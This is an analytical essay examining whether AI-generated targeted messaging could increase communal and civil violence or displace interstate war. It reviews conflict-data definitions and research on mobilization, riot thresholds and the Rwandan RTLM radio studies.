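# Could AI-targeted messaging shift conflict from wars between states toward communal and civil violence?

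## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Political scientists sort armed conflict by who fights whom. In an interstate conflict, the governments of two or more states fight each other. In a civil conflict, a government fights an organised group inside its own state. In communal violence, which need not involve a government, groups that differ in religion, ethnicity or caste attack each other, or a mob attacks members of such a group, as in riots and lynchings. Persuasion plays some part in all three, since somebody has to convince people to fight, or at least to tolerate the violence. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made persuasive writing very cheap to produce. Some analysts fear that this will cause more riots, ethnic killing and civil war, and that conflict will shift from between states to within them.

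AI-targeted messaging is text, audio, video or chat that AI generates and a sender aims at chosen groups or individuals. The fear that it could shift conflict from wars between states toward communal and civil violence combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The increase claim, the simplest, is that AI-targeted messaging raises the amount of communal and civil violence. Good evidence for it would be more violence in places that received such messages than in similar places that did not, or court records in which attackers say a particular message led them to take part. Evidence against it would be heavy exposure with no difference in violence, or signs that AI text had only replaced human propaganda that already reached everyone inclined to act on it, since the violence would then have happened anyway. Rising violence in a year of rising AI use is very weak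 evidence, because AI use has risen in calm countries as well as violent ones.

The fragmentation claim is that cheap messaging also splits the violence among more armed groups, as one side of a conflict breaks into several that act separately. This could happen without any extra deaths, if twice as many groups did the same total amount of killing. A rising number of groups per conflict would support the claim if the new groups got their recruits or money through messaging they could not have afforded before. The claim would fail if would-be commanders with excellent propaganda still lost their fighters because they lacked pay and weapons, or if the largest organisation used the same tools to absorb its rivals.

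The substitution claim, that internal violence takes the place of war between states, goes furthest. It depends on the increase claim, because messaging that adds no internal violence cannot cause internal violence to replace anything. Supporting it requires evidence that wars between states become rarer as internal violence grows, and that governments stir up a rival's population where they would once have attacked. If both kinds of conflict rise together, the substitution claim is false, even though the increase claim may be true. The fact that most war is internal does not support substitution, because internal war predominated long before AI-targeted messaging existed. Civil wars killed 16.2 million people between 1945 and 1999, five times as many as interstate conflicts did, according to a study that Betz (2025) cites in *Civil War Comes to the West, Part II*.

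### What the conflict counts include

Much of the evidence on these claims comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden. All its categories require at least 25 deaths in a calendar year, and those deaths must occur in a particular place.

| Uppsala category | Who uses force against whom | Where the 25 deaths must fall |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate conflict | One government against another, over territory or power | Between one pair of governments |
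| Civil conflict (Uppsala's "intrastate") | A government against a named opposition group, over territory or power | Between the government and one such group |
| Non-state conflict | Two organised groups, neither of them a government | Between one pair of groups |
| One-sided violence | A government or a named group against unarmed civilians | Among the victims of that one government or group |
| Violent political protest | Loosely organised civilians against the state, over territory or power | In such protests during the year |

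Violent political protest is a later addition, which Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022) introduced in *Violent Political Protest*.

Most riots and lynchings are left out of this table. Suppose a rumour about kidnappers spreads by phone, and over one year crowds in twenty villages each kill two strangers, forty people in all. The killings are not one-sided violence, because the crowds have no announced name. They are not non-state conflict, because the victims do not fight back, and they fit none of the remaining categories, because nobody is challenging the state. If one named organisation had killed the same forty people, UCDP would record one-sided violence.

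Riots between two communities are more likely to be counted. The *UCDP Non-state Conflict Codebook* (Pettersson, 2025) includes unnamed groups if there is a clear pattern of connected incidents in which both sides use force. Sticks, stones and fire count as arms. Its example is the 2012 fighting between supporters of two Egyptian football teams, al-Ahly and al-Masry. A riot that kills fifteen people and leads to no further incidents is not counted. Neither is a pogrom in which only one side attacks, unless a government or a named group carries it out.

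A flat Uppsala curve therefore cannot rule out that AI has stirred up mob violence, because the data do not include lynch mobs. Changes in the non-state figures do not always reflect communal violence either, since those figures also cover battles between Mexican drug cartels. Pettersson's dataset codes each conflict by how the fighters organise, and only her third level, for groups with a shared ethnic, clan, religious, national or tribal identity, comes close to communal violence.

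ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026) uses a different kind of count. ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation, logs each riot as a single event. Of more than a million protests and riots over roughly six years, 11.3 per cent, or more than 110,000, were riots. These figures include violence that Uppsala's threshold excludes, but ACLED's riots include violent demonstrations of every sort and cluster around elections and political disputes, so a rise in them is only a starting point for studying communal violence.

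UCDP applies the 25-death threshold to each pair of opponents, so a conflict can drop out of the data when a rebel group fragments, even if just as many people are dying. For example, if fighting between a government and a rebel group kills 60 people a year, and the group then splits into three factions whose fights with the government each kill 20, the data no longer include the conflict.

Under the other rule, UCDP labels a civil conflict "internationalized" when another government sends in soldiers, but still counts it as internal. This holds even if soldiers of two governments fight each other, as long as the original dispute is between a government and a rebel group. Part of an apparent shift toward internal war may therefore be states fighting on another country's territory. The distinction is lost in headlines about "state-based" conflict, because that term covers both interstate and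 civil conflicts.

### Four things AI can change in a message

The word "targeted" covers four operations. AI can write a message, choose who receives it, deliver it, and hold a conversation with the recipient. It may improve one of these operations without changing the others. Delivery includes picking the time and channel and getting past a platform's moderators. Personalization, which fits a message to what is known about one recipient, combines writing the message with choosing the recipient.

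Analysts disagree about which of the four is most dangerous. Justin Pelletier, a security researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, stresses the choosing. His article *From Coupons To Conflict* (2026), republished by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, starts from marketing systems that sort customers by behaviour and reach them when their phones enter a given area. Strategists, he writes, now release thousands of versions of a story at once, watch how different groups respond, and adjust. *Preparing for Next-Generation Information Warfare with Generative AI* (Pauwels, 2024) is more concerned with the answering back. It describes chatbots that hold seemingly authentic conversations and slip in manipulative content tailored to the user's psychological profile.

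Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that language models shift political attitudes by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, with no need for psychological profiles. If he is right, rules that keep personal data away from propagandists would do little good, and a campaign with no personal data could be nearly as effective as one with detailed data on every household. Experiments can settle much of this disagreement by giving some people a tailored message and others an untailored one.

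Keeping the four separate also helps in interpreting older cases. When a platform's ranking software shows a human-written post to more people, it changes only the delivery. The record of social media before 2022 is therefore evidence about delivery and a poor guide to what AI writing or AI conversation adds.

Some harms fall outside the definition. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse* (2026) examines ordinary answers from AI models to people in societies at war. It documents failures such as drawing false equivalence about atrocities and missing dehumanising language, and argues that these can reinforce divisions and escalate conflict. The answers may well be dangerous, but nobody has aimed them at anyone, so findings about them neither support nor weaken a claim about targeted messaging.

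### Natural experiments and standard deviations

Researchers cannot send incitement to half the villages of a district to see whether it causes violence. The best substitute is a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident to compare exposed and unexposed people. Suppose a radio station broadcasts hatred and ridges happen to block the signal to some villages. If 12 in every 1,000 people join attacks where the signal arrives, and 10 in every 1,000 where it does not, the broadcasts account for the extra 2, provided the ridges affect participation only by blocking radio. Ridges also keep out roads, traders and armed gangs. If they do that here, the study may wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to the broadcasts. One sign of this error is a difference between the two sets of villages before the station went on air, and a careful study will report a check for it. Even a sound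 result holds only for that medium in that place and time.

Persuasion experiments usually report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. If people rate their hostility toward a neighbouring group from 0 to 100, with an average of 40 and an SD of 20, about two-thirds of them will typically fall between 20 and 60. A message that raises the average by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. This is a small effect, enough to move a person from the middle of the original ratings to above about 54 per cent of them.

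A small shift in average willingness to attack can still matter at the extremes. If willingness follows a bell curve and only people at least 3 SD above the average would ever act, about 1,350 people in a million are potential attackers. Moving everyone up by 0.1 SD increases that number by 38 per cent, to about 1,870. This calculation assumes that a message moves the most extreme people as much as everyone else, and that willingness turns into action whatever the police and the neighbours do. Most experiments measure attitudes, usually soon after the message. An effect of 0.1 SD on an attitude does not mean 10 per cent more violence, and any estimate of violence based on attitudes is unsound unless it states how it gets from one to the other.

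### Who holds which claim

No author appears to have stated all three claims together. The increase claim has the most supporters, who tend to state it conditionally. Writing about Africa in *Foreign Policy* in 2024, the Somali economist Abdullahi Alim warned that AI built to dodge content moderation "could light the match of the continent's next war". ADF's *Experts Warn of AI-Powered Disinformation* (2024) quotes his article. Pelletier lists ethnic violence last, after changed election outcomes and pressure on domestic policy, and writes that propagandists need only nudge enough people at the right moment to "even trigger ethnic violence". Pauwels writes that parties to conflicts already use manipulated information to justify attacks on civilians and to recruit young people, though the sources she cites for this are about information warfare in general.

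None of them offers a measurement. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Bending the Baobab*, an essay on the Sahel, acknowledges the limits of its evidence more openly than most. Its author expects AI disinformation to worsen the region's existing conflicts but concedes that a causal link to particular crises is "difficult" to establish. Other sources describe effects in both directions. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that hateful AI content has encouraged political violence, but also that AI surveillance lets governments find and suppress their opponents, which would tend to make rebellion harder. Just Security's *AI Can Fuel or Prevent Atrocities* discusses both AI-generated fake grassroots movements and AI systems that could give early warning of mass killing.

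The fragmentation claim has no clear source. WITNESS's *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict* (2024), from a human-rights group that works with video, predicted "decentralized disinformation networks" within two to three years, a period now ending. The newsletter TechLetters, in *AI propaganda factories*, describes propaganda spreading from state agencies to what it calls "bedroom micro-actors". Both describe a growing number of people who can run a campaign, but neither infers that more propagandists would lead to more armed groups.

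David Betz, a war-studies scholar at King's College London, comes closest to arguing for substitution. In *Civil War Comes to the West* (2023) he expected civil war to dominate Western military affairs in the coming years, and in the 2025 sequel he called the main threat to the West "not external but internal". He considers wars between states the lesser danger to Western countries but does not predict fewer of them. AI is not part of his explanation, which blames identity politics, economic decline and collapsing trust, with social media as an aggravating factor.

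Betz's probabilities also deserve caution. He starts from a 4 per cent yearly chance of civil war in a country where the conditions for it exist. That gives 18.5 per cent over five years, and an 87 per cent chance of civil war in at least one of ten such countries. This calculation is correct if the risks in the ten countries are independent, but his next step assumes that war in one can spread to the others. He puts the chance of that spread at 50 per cent, and the chance that a war starts in one country and reaches all the rest at about 60 per cent, but half of 87 is about 43. Most of the result comes from his initial decision that ten European countries meet the conditions.

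Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue for nearly the reverse of substitution. They say that civil wars, proxy wars and wars among smaller states make a war between great powers more likely, because rival patrons get drawn in and because AI-made disinformation damages the communication that defuses crises. On this view, internal and interstate violence rise together. The year 2025 did bring a record number of conflicts between states, according to Uppsala University's *Record number of conflicts between states*. But they rate escalation through proxy wars only "somewhat likely" to raise the danger, say the effect may be small, and acknowledge that dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts never led to direct war between the superpowers.

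## How people are drawn into communal and civil violence

Before a message leads to a killing, its recipient has to believe it, or at least fear that it is true, and decide that acting on it is worth the danger. He has to learn where others are gathering, go there and find a weapon, and the police have to be unable or unwilling to stop the crowd. Political scientists call this process mobilization, and much of their research on it is about why so few people join. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the government itself organised the killing of the Tutsi minority, yet McDoom (2013) estimates in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* that only about one in five men of the Hutu majority committed an act of violence.

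### The collective-action problem

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share a goal often fail to act together. If everyone in a group will enjoy the gain, each member does best when the others do the work. Violence is an extreme case, because participants also risk injury, prison or death.

Suppose 200 men could drive a rival community off disputed land, and every household in their village would then gain land worth 100 days' wages, whether or not it had sent a fighter. If one extra man raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, his joining gains his household half a day's wages on average, and he may die. If propaganda convinces him that the land is worth twice as much, he would still expect to gain only one day's wages for his household, so he stays at home.

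Armed groups get round this problem mostly by giving pay, loot or protection only to those who join and punishing those who refuse, rather than by argument. Neighbours similarly shame men who hang back. Propaganda is most likely to work on people who value taking part for its own sake, as revenge or as a duty, because they get that reward even if their side loses.

Staying at home during a riot may be dangerous too. The political scientist Alexandra Scacco surveyed nearly 800 people about the Christian–Muslim riots in two Nigerian cities, Kaduna in 2000 and Jos in 2001. In *Anatomy of a Riot* (2012), she argues that where the state cannot protect its citizens, poor people are especially exposed once a riot begins, so they are more willing to fight to defend their homes and families. A report that attackers are on the way can therefore lead them to fight, even if it is false and doesn't make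 them hate the other side more.

### What separates participants from their neighbours

A study of what makes people join has to include people who did not, because interviews with fighters alone can mislead badly. McDoom cites a study by Marc Sageman of 172 participants in the modern jihad, 75 per cent of whom already had ties to other jihadis or joined with friends and relatives. That figure alone can't show whether ties draw people in, because it leaves open how many people with the same ties stayed out.

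In *Who Fights?*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2008) compared interviews with more than a thousand former fighters from Sierra Leone's civil war of 1991 to 2002 and 184 civilians who had not fought. The main rebel force was the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), and local militias fought it on the government's side. Humphreys and Weinstein found some support for each of the usual explanations, including grievance, material reward and social pressure. However, poverty, lack of schooling and political alienation predicted joining the militias as well as the rebels. If resentment of the government drove people to rebel, it should not also have predicted fighting on the government's side.

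One explanation they offer is that such people are easier to draw into violence in general, or easier for leaders to manipulate. This lends some support to the fear about messaging, since it suggests that whoever reaches these people first could decide which side they fight on. But the RUF often recruited by force. Most of its fighters in the survey said the rebels had abducted them, and only 46 said they had volunteered.

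Of those 46 volunteers, 28 per cent had ties to the rebels, compared with 21 per cent of the civilians. Humphreys and Weinstein considered social sanctions important in drawing people in. These figures alone are weak evidence for that, because the gap amounts to about three of the 46 volunteers and could easily be due to chance.

Scacco's evidence on ties is stronger. McDoom reports figures from an earlier version of Scacco's work, covering 174 rioters and 530 people who did not riot. Rioters knew 14 other rioters on average, while non-rioters knew 5. Some of these acquaintances may have met during the riots, so the gap beforehand was probably smaller. But people who had attended community meetings or belonged to voluntary associations before the riots were also more likely to join, and the riots cannot have caused that earlier involvement. Poverty mattered only in combination with such connections,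 and only when measured by people's own ratings. Scacco's companion paper, *External Validity*, used national survey data and also found that people who were both poor and closely linked into local networks were more likely to join violent demonstrations. The data covered violent demonstrations of every kind, so they support the finding on ethnic riots only indirectly.

McDoom studied a single Rwandan community, the sector of Tare. His assistants mapped where each of its 3,426 residents lived in April 1994. He identified participants from the records of the gacaca, the community courts that tried genocide crimes, and defined a participant as someone who had joined an attack group that killed at least one person. Because some witnesses and judges could be pressured, he counted a person as a suspect only if the name also appeared on a list that confessed perpetrators had drawn up in prison.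 He ran a separate analysis of the people the courts convicted.

The killers lived in clusters. Each extra percentage point of convicted killers among the people living within 100 metres of a man raised his odds of taking part by 4 per cent. Ten extra points would raise the odds by about half, enough to take a man's chance of joining from 20 per cent to about 27. The effect faded with distance and, for convicted killers, had vanished at 300 metres. The effect within households was far larger, with each extra percentage point of participants among a man's relatives at home raising his odds by 21 to 25 per cent. That figure cannot hold over a wide range. In a household of five, one participant among the other four is a difference of 25 points, which would multiply a man's odds more than a hundredfold. The finding that killers came from the same homes is therefore more certain than the exact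 size of the effect.

McDoom thinks the cause was social influence, with neighbours and relatives pressing one another to join or to stay out. The cause could also be that neighbours share land problems and local leaders, or that an organiser went from door to door and recruited men who never spoke to one another. McDoom controlled for household size, population density and the steepness of the land, among other things, but mapping cannot fully separate influence from shared circumstances. Other research on Rwanda does suggest that personal contact was important. Scott Straus, whom McDoom quotes, surveyed 210 convicted killers who had confessed, and described their recruitment as "direct face-to-face mobilization" at shops, on roads or at home. In an interview with his university, LSE, McDoom also said that killers had much larger social networks than people who took no part.

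The killers in Tare were mostly settled men with families, not the angry, jobless youths a campaign might be expected to target. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 37.8 per cent of the convicted, against 13.7 per cent of everyone else, and being the head of a household raised the odds of being among the convicted at least sixfold. McDoom suggests that this pattern may be particular to genocide, where the state backs the violence and taking part is less risky than rebelling.

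All three studies give more weight to personal ties than to belief, but their evidence on belief is weaker. McDoom's records show where people lived and with whom, but not what they thought, so they cannot show that belief mattered less. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, researchers asked about attitudes after the violence, when people had reason to reinterpret their motives. Defendants in court have a similar reason, since blaming a broadcast or a post may get them a lighter sentence. A useful check is whether a defendant's neighbours received the same message and stayed at home. If most of them did, the message may still have been necessary, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

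### Organisers, police and private quarrels

Participants in communal violence rarely assemble on their own. Paul Brass, an American political scientist who studied northern India for decades, argued in *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003) that towns with frequent riots have what he called institutionalized riot systems, standing networks of politicians, local toughs, students, journalists and others who know their roles. Some of them keep grievances alive between riots by publicising every insult, stolen idol or quarrel over a procession. Others recognise when an incident could grow, and bring out the crowds. Afterwards, others tell the public that the riot was a spontaneous outburst of anger.

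If Brass is right, provocative stories are common in such towns and most lead to nothing. It takes a network able to gather people at short notice to turn one into a riot. Making such stories easier to produce would then add little to the risk. Better stories would also have little effect in a town without a network, unless the messages helped somebody build one. This account is hard to test because researchers tend to notice a riot system only after a riot. A fair test would need a list of networks drawn up in advance, including some in towns that stayed calm.

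Steven Wilkinson's *Votes and Violence* (2004) argues that India's state governments, which control the police, can nearly always stop a Hindu–Muslim riot by ordering the police to act, and that whether they do so depends on votes. A governing party protects Muslims when it relies on their support, or when so many parties compete that it may soon need a coalition partner that does. Otherwise, it has less reason to act. Local politicians can gain from a riot before a close election because it can push Hindus of different castes to vote together. Wilkinson compared these predictions with records of riots from 1950 to 1995.

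The violence in Gujarat in 2002 illustrates his point. After a train fire killed dozens of Hindu passengers and people blamed a Muslim crowd, Hindu mobs killed hundreds of Muslims in the state. News of the fire spread across India, but no other state had killing on that scale. Wilkinson attributes much of the difference to the government of Gujarat, whose ruling party did not depend on Muslim votes. The difference could also reflect the fact that the fire happened in Gujarat, which had a long history of riots. Still, inflammatory news alone does not easily explain why other states avoided violence on that scale.

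Peace is normal, even between groups that dislike each other. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), James Fearon and David Laitin compared the ethnic violence recorded in Africa between 1960 and 1979 with the number of pairs of neighbouring groups that might have fought. Roughly five in every 10,000 pairs fought in a given year. Including small, unrecorded clashes would raise the figure, though probably not enough to make violence common.

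Fearon and Laitin offered two explanations of how groups keep the peace without relying on the police. In the first, people avoid quarrels with the other group because they fear that any quarrel could spiral into fighting between the two groups as a whole. In the second, each group punishes its own troublemakers, and the other group expects this and so leaves the punishment to them. For example, if a young man robs a trader from another group and his own elders make him return the money, the trader's relatives have no need for revenge.

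A message can damage either arrangement, for instance by persuading the trader's relatives that the elders planned the robbery. But most such messages would reach people who have lived with these suspicions for years without fighting. Lists of places where hate speech preceded a massacre therefore prove little, because they leave out the far more numerous places where people heard the same things and nobody died.

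Good relations between neighbours can also fail to prevent violence. McDoom reports that relations in Tare had been good before the genocide, and that the sector had 38 mixed marriages, mostly between Hutu men and Tutsi women. Attackers still killed almost all of the sector's Tutsi within four days. Having Tutsi neighbours did not reduce a man's odds of joining the killing.

In civil wars, the reasons for a particular killing may have little to do with what the war is about. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas drew on the Greek civil war of the 1940s and many other conflicts to show that people often use a war to settle private scores. A man might denounce his neighbour as a collaborator because of a boundary dispute or a failed courtship. The armed group, which relies on informers, kills the neighbour, and the death is officially recorded as political. Kalyvas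 treats such violence as the joint product of armed groups and the local people who give them names.

Someone who compares propaganda from such a war with its death toll may therefore blame the propaganda for deaths that came from land disputes. The error is evident when victims' closeness to particular accusers is a better predictor of who died than their politics. Private motives also limit what personalized messages could add, since a man who wants his neighbour's field already has a reason to act. A message may still influence him if it tells him that an armed group has arrived and will listen to him.

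### How small differences decide the size of a riot

People also watch one another when deciding whether to join a riot. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the share of the group he has to see rioting before he joins. Someone with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone. A cautious person may wait until 80 or 90 per cent have joined, when he is unlikely to be arrested.

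Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

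His general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F gives the share of people whose thresholds are at or below that level. If 60 per cent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when everyone whose threshold has been met is already rioting.

Under this rule, a small persuasive effect could matter greatly in one place and not at all in another. If thresholds in one town follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and an SD of 12, the riot stalls at about 4 per cent of the crowd. A message that lowers everyone's threshold by one point, less than 0.1 SD, makes the riot spread to practically the whole crowd. In a calmer town with an average threshold of 35 and the same spread, the same message does not set off a riot. An experiment that measured the message's effect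 on attitudes would find the same small effect in both towns.

Real crowds probably depend less on any one person. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates crowds in which people sometimes act against their own thresholds and rioters can go home. With an average error rate of only about 3 per cent, most of the unpredictability disappeared. One missing person no longer decided the result, because sooner or later somebody else joined early by chance. Riots could even begin without an instigator, and these effects grew stronger in larger groups.

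The size of a riot then depends more reliably on how strongly the group as a whole wants to riot. A message that shifts everyone slightly is therefore more dangerous than one that converts a single volatile person, and arresting that person is less useful. Both studies are models, and Granovetter did not measure anyone's threshold or discuss where thresholds come from.

Messages can also change what people think others are doing. A man with a threshold of 20 joins a riot when he believes 20 others are rioting, so false reports or fabricated footage of a large crowd might bring him into the street when only two people are there. He may go home when he sees how few there are, so the deception works only if enough people believe it at the same time to form a real crowd.

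### Where a message can act

Some steps between a message and an attack depend on what people think or know, while others depend on things a message cannot supply.

| Link | What has to happen | Can a message act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A person accepts that the other group is guilty or dangerous | Yes, though many who believe this never take part |
| Fear | He expects an attack and thinks no one will protect him | Yes, most easily where the police have failed before |
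| Gathering | He learns where and when to go, and expects company | Yes, and a plain message will do |
| Permission | He thinks that leaders or officials approve | Partly, since an official who is present carries more weight |
| Personal pressure | Someone he knows asks him and will remember a refusal | Only a little, unless it comes from someone he knows |
| Weapons and money | The group has arms, transport, food or pay | No, beyond appeals for donations |
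| Police response | The police stay away, join in or arrive too late | No, except slowly, through voters |

Psychology experiments suggest why a sense of permission weakens at a distance. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, a man who looked like a scientist told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. As McDoom recounts, 26 of the 40 volunteers went on until the victim, an actor, stopped crying out. When Milgram later repeated the experiment with the scientist giving orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 obeyed to the end. A laboratory experiment is very different from a lynching, and the volunteers had no quarrel with the victim, but the drop fits the finding that killers in Rwanda mostly responded to people who were physically present.

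Messaging cannot change how the police act in the short run because they follow orders. Over several years, however, messages that change how people vote could alter a government's reasons for protecting a minority, in the way Wilkinson describes. A study that tracks exposure and violence over a few weeks would miss this effect.

A sceptic can use all this to argue that a lack of persuasion seldom prevents violence. Hatred is much more common than massacres, so massacres must also depend on something scarcer, such as organisation, weapons or a police force willing to look away. On this view, AI would add persuasion to violent places that already have plenty of it.

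The timing of the killing in Tare gives the sceptic some support. Rwanda's president died on 6 April 1994, and extremists took over the government within days. Radio stations were already broadcasting against the Tutsi. Yet the attacks in Tare began only on 19 April, the day after the new president visited the commune to mobilize the Hutu population. If broadcast hatred had been enough, the killing should have started sooner. At about the same time, the government dismissed the prefect of Butare, the region's chief official, who had been holding the violence back, so the delay may owe more to him than to the lack of a presidential visit. Either way, the authorities' consent had been missing. But a presidential visit is itself a kind of message, so although the case is evidence against the power of hateful content, a signal that killing will go unpunished could still be powerful.

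McDoom told LSE that in some other areas of Rwanda, violence began before the extremists controlled the state, even where local officials opposed it. This suggested to him that pressure also came from ordinary people. A review in E-International Relations of his later book quotes his conclusion that the killing became nationwide only after "the centre fell to extremists".

Nigeria fits the sceptic's argument less well. Poor people in Kaduna and Jos who expected no help from the police had a reason to fight as soon as they thought the other side was coming, and they already had neighbours to gather with. On a given evening they might not believe an attack was imminent, but a rumour, even a badly written one, can convince them within minutes. *Routing ethnic violence in a divided city* (Madueke, 2018) traced the paths of armed mobs in Jos and found that attackers often came from outside the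 neighbourhood. People who have lived through such attacks have good reason to take a warning about strangers seriously.

So the objection is strongest where the state controls the violence and riot networks already circulate more stories than they can use. It is weakest where protection has collapsed, people know one another well and nobody is sure what the other side is planning. Such places are probably a minority, which makes the effect hard to detect. Suppose 100 towns start with the same yearly risk of a riot, 5 of them are in this condition, and a wave of messages doubles the risk only in those 5. The average risk then rises by only 5 per cent, which in a national study would probably look like ordinary variation from one year to the next.

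## What studies of radio, phones and social media find about violence

Economists and political scientists have studied how media affect violence by comparing places that a signal or platform reached with similar places that it missed. They use this method because violence depends on much besides persuasion, so nobody can tell from the content of a broadcast how many people it led to kill. Some studies found more violence in the places reached, and others found less.

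### Hate radio in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on air in July 1993, nine months before the Rwandan genocide. Hardliners close to the government founded it, and popular music, gossip and phone-in programmes soon made it the country's favourite station. When extremists took over the government in April 1994, RTLM broadcast on their behalf. Its presenters described the Tutsi as an enemy about to seize power, urged listeners to kill them and made it clear that the authorities would not punish the killers.

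In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the hills that blocked RTLM's signal to some villages as a natural experiment. He entered the position and power of the station's two transmitters into broadcast-planning software and calculated the share of each village's area where an ordinary radio would pick up the station. He then compared villages within the same commune, a unit of about ten villages, allowing for their distance from the transmitter, altitude and hilliness. The remaining differences in coverage came mostly from whether a hilltop happened to stand in the way, and had no detectable link with other features of the villages, such as population or distance to the nearest road.

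In his study of RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that incited the 1994 genocide, David Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence by the number of people the gacaca courts prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages. Full radio coverage raised that number by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage, but few villages had close to full coverage, and in the typical village the signal reached only a tenth of the land. He attributed about 51,000 participants nationwide, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station.

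The effect was much larger for organised killers. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed 29 per cent of prosecutions for militia violence to RTLM, against 6.5 per cent of those for violence by other civilians. Men in a village with no signal were more likely to join a militia if villages within 10 kilometres could hear the station, probably because militiamen who had listened to it went from village to village recruiting. He attributed roughly 22,000 militia participants to RTLM, 16,000 of them to this spread between villages and 6,000 to coverage in their own village. A study that compared only villages with and without a signal would have missed most of the effect.

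He also checked whether radio of any kind had the same effect. Coverage by Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no difference to prosecutions. Prosecutions are an imperfect record of killing, since a village where nearly all the Tutsi died had few witnesses left to accuse anyone, so he also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 in which mothers reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM's signal was better, but only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide. His estimate that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths is much less certain, because it assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

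The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued against the popular view that RTLM was the main cause of the killing. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he compared four guesses at the station's range with the dates on which violence began in about two-thirds of the country's communes, and none clearly matched. He also noted that most of the killing happened in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. When he asked convicted killers whether radio had led them to take part, 85 per cent of the 176 who answered said no, and none of the killers named radio as the most important reason.

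Some of this evidence is weak. Only four of the 34 recordings he analysed are known to come from the first month, when most of the victims died. His doubts about the station's range relied partly on a technician who told the tribunal that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in Kigali. But according to specifications that Yanagizawa-Drott obtained from Rwanda's broadcasting agency, it was ten times as powerful.

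Straus's findings agree with a statistical estimate in which radio caused a tenth of all participation in the violence, and a larger share of participation by militias. He concluded that radio had "marginal and conditional" effects, and that it encouraged hardliners and helped them coordinate. The 15 per cent of killers who said radio had led them to take part also tended to commit more violence and to be leaders. Self-reports are weak evidence for any exact share, though, because killers may overlook radio's influence on whoever recruited them.

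In a later critique, *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) questions whether the signal is a good measure of listening. People in this part of Africa carried radios to the fields, listened in groups and passed on what they had heard. One militia member spent his mornings listening to RTLM on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbours what he had heard. Danning also notes that 34 per cent of households owned a radio although the signal reached only about 20 per cent of the population. This is weak evidence against the signal measure, since people out of RTLM's range could still listen to Radio Rwanda.

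If villagers without a signal heard the broadcasts anyway, listening differed less between villages than reception did. That would usually make the estimate of RTLM's effect too low. The estimate would be too high only if reception was correlated with some other cause of violence. Danning suggests this could have happened because terrain may have affected both the signal and whether families lived on hillsides or in valleys, but he does not show that hillside families killed more.

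Danning then tested whether reception helped to predict violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict the rest. The model correctly identified which of two randomly chosen villages had more prosecutions 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio variable and 64.5 per cent without it.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose two villages would have had 300 and 500 prosecutions without RTLM. If better reception in the first village adds 12 per cent, roughly the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in coverage, it has 336 prosecutions, still far fewer than the second. Reception can therefore add tens of thousands of participants nationally while rarely changing which of two villages has more. The test does show that a map of RTLM's signal would have been almost no help in forecasting where the killing would be worst.

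Danning worked for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary for general readers, he accepts that some broadcasts directly helped people who were already killing, for instance by telling them where to find victims. But he disputes that hate speech turned peaceful neighbours into killers. Yanagizawa-Drott's figures do not settle this, because listeners might have joined in out of new hatred, out of fear of the militias or because they now knew they could loot without punishment.

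### Radio in Croatia and central Africa

In Rwanda, the broadcasters spoke to the group they wanted to mobilize. Hostile messages also reach the people they insult, and a natural experiment on the border between Croatia and Serbia shows how this affects them. More than ten years after the two countries' war of 1991 to 1995, Serbian public radio was still broadcasting nationalist programmes to Serbs. The signal reached some Croatian villages, where people could easily follow the programmes because the two languages are so similar.

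DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, took an ordinary radio to 139 Croatian villages near the border and recorded where it picked up Serbian stations. Villages that received them gave extreme nationalist parties 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in the 2007 election, where the usual share was about 7 per cent. They were also more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the village centre. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. To test the link directly, the researchers played 80 Croatian students either Croatian broadcasts alone or a mix of Croatian and Serbian ones. Those who heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs, but not to Bosnians or Hungarians. A private Serbian station that was more neutral towards Croats also had this effect, though a smaller one.

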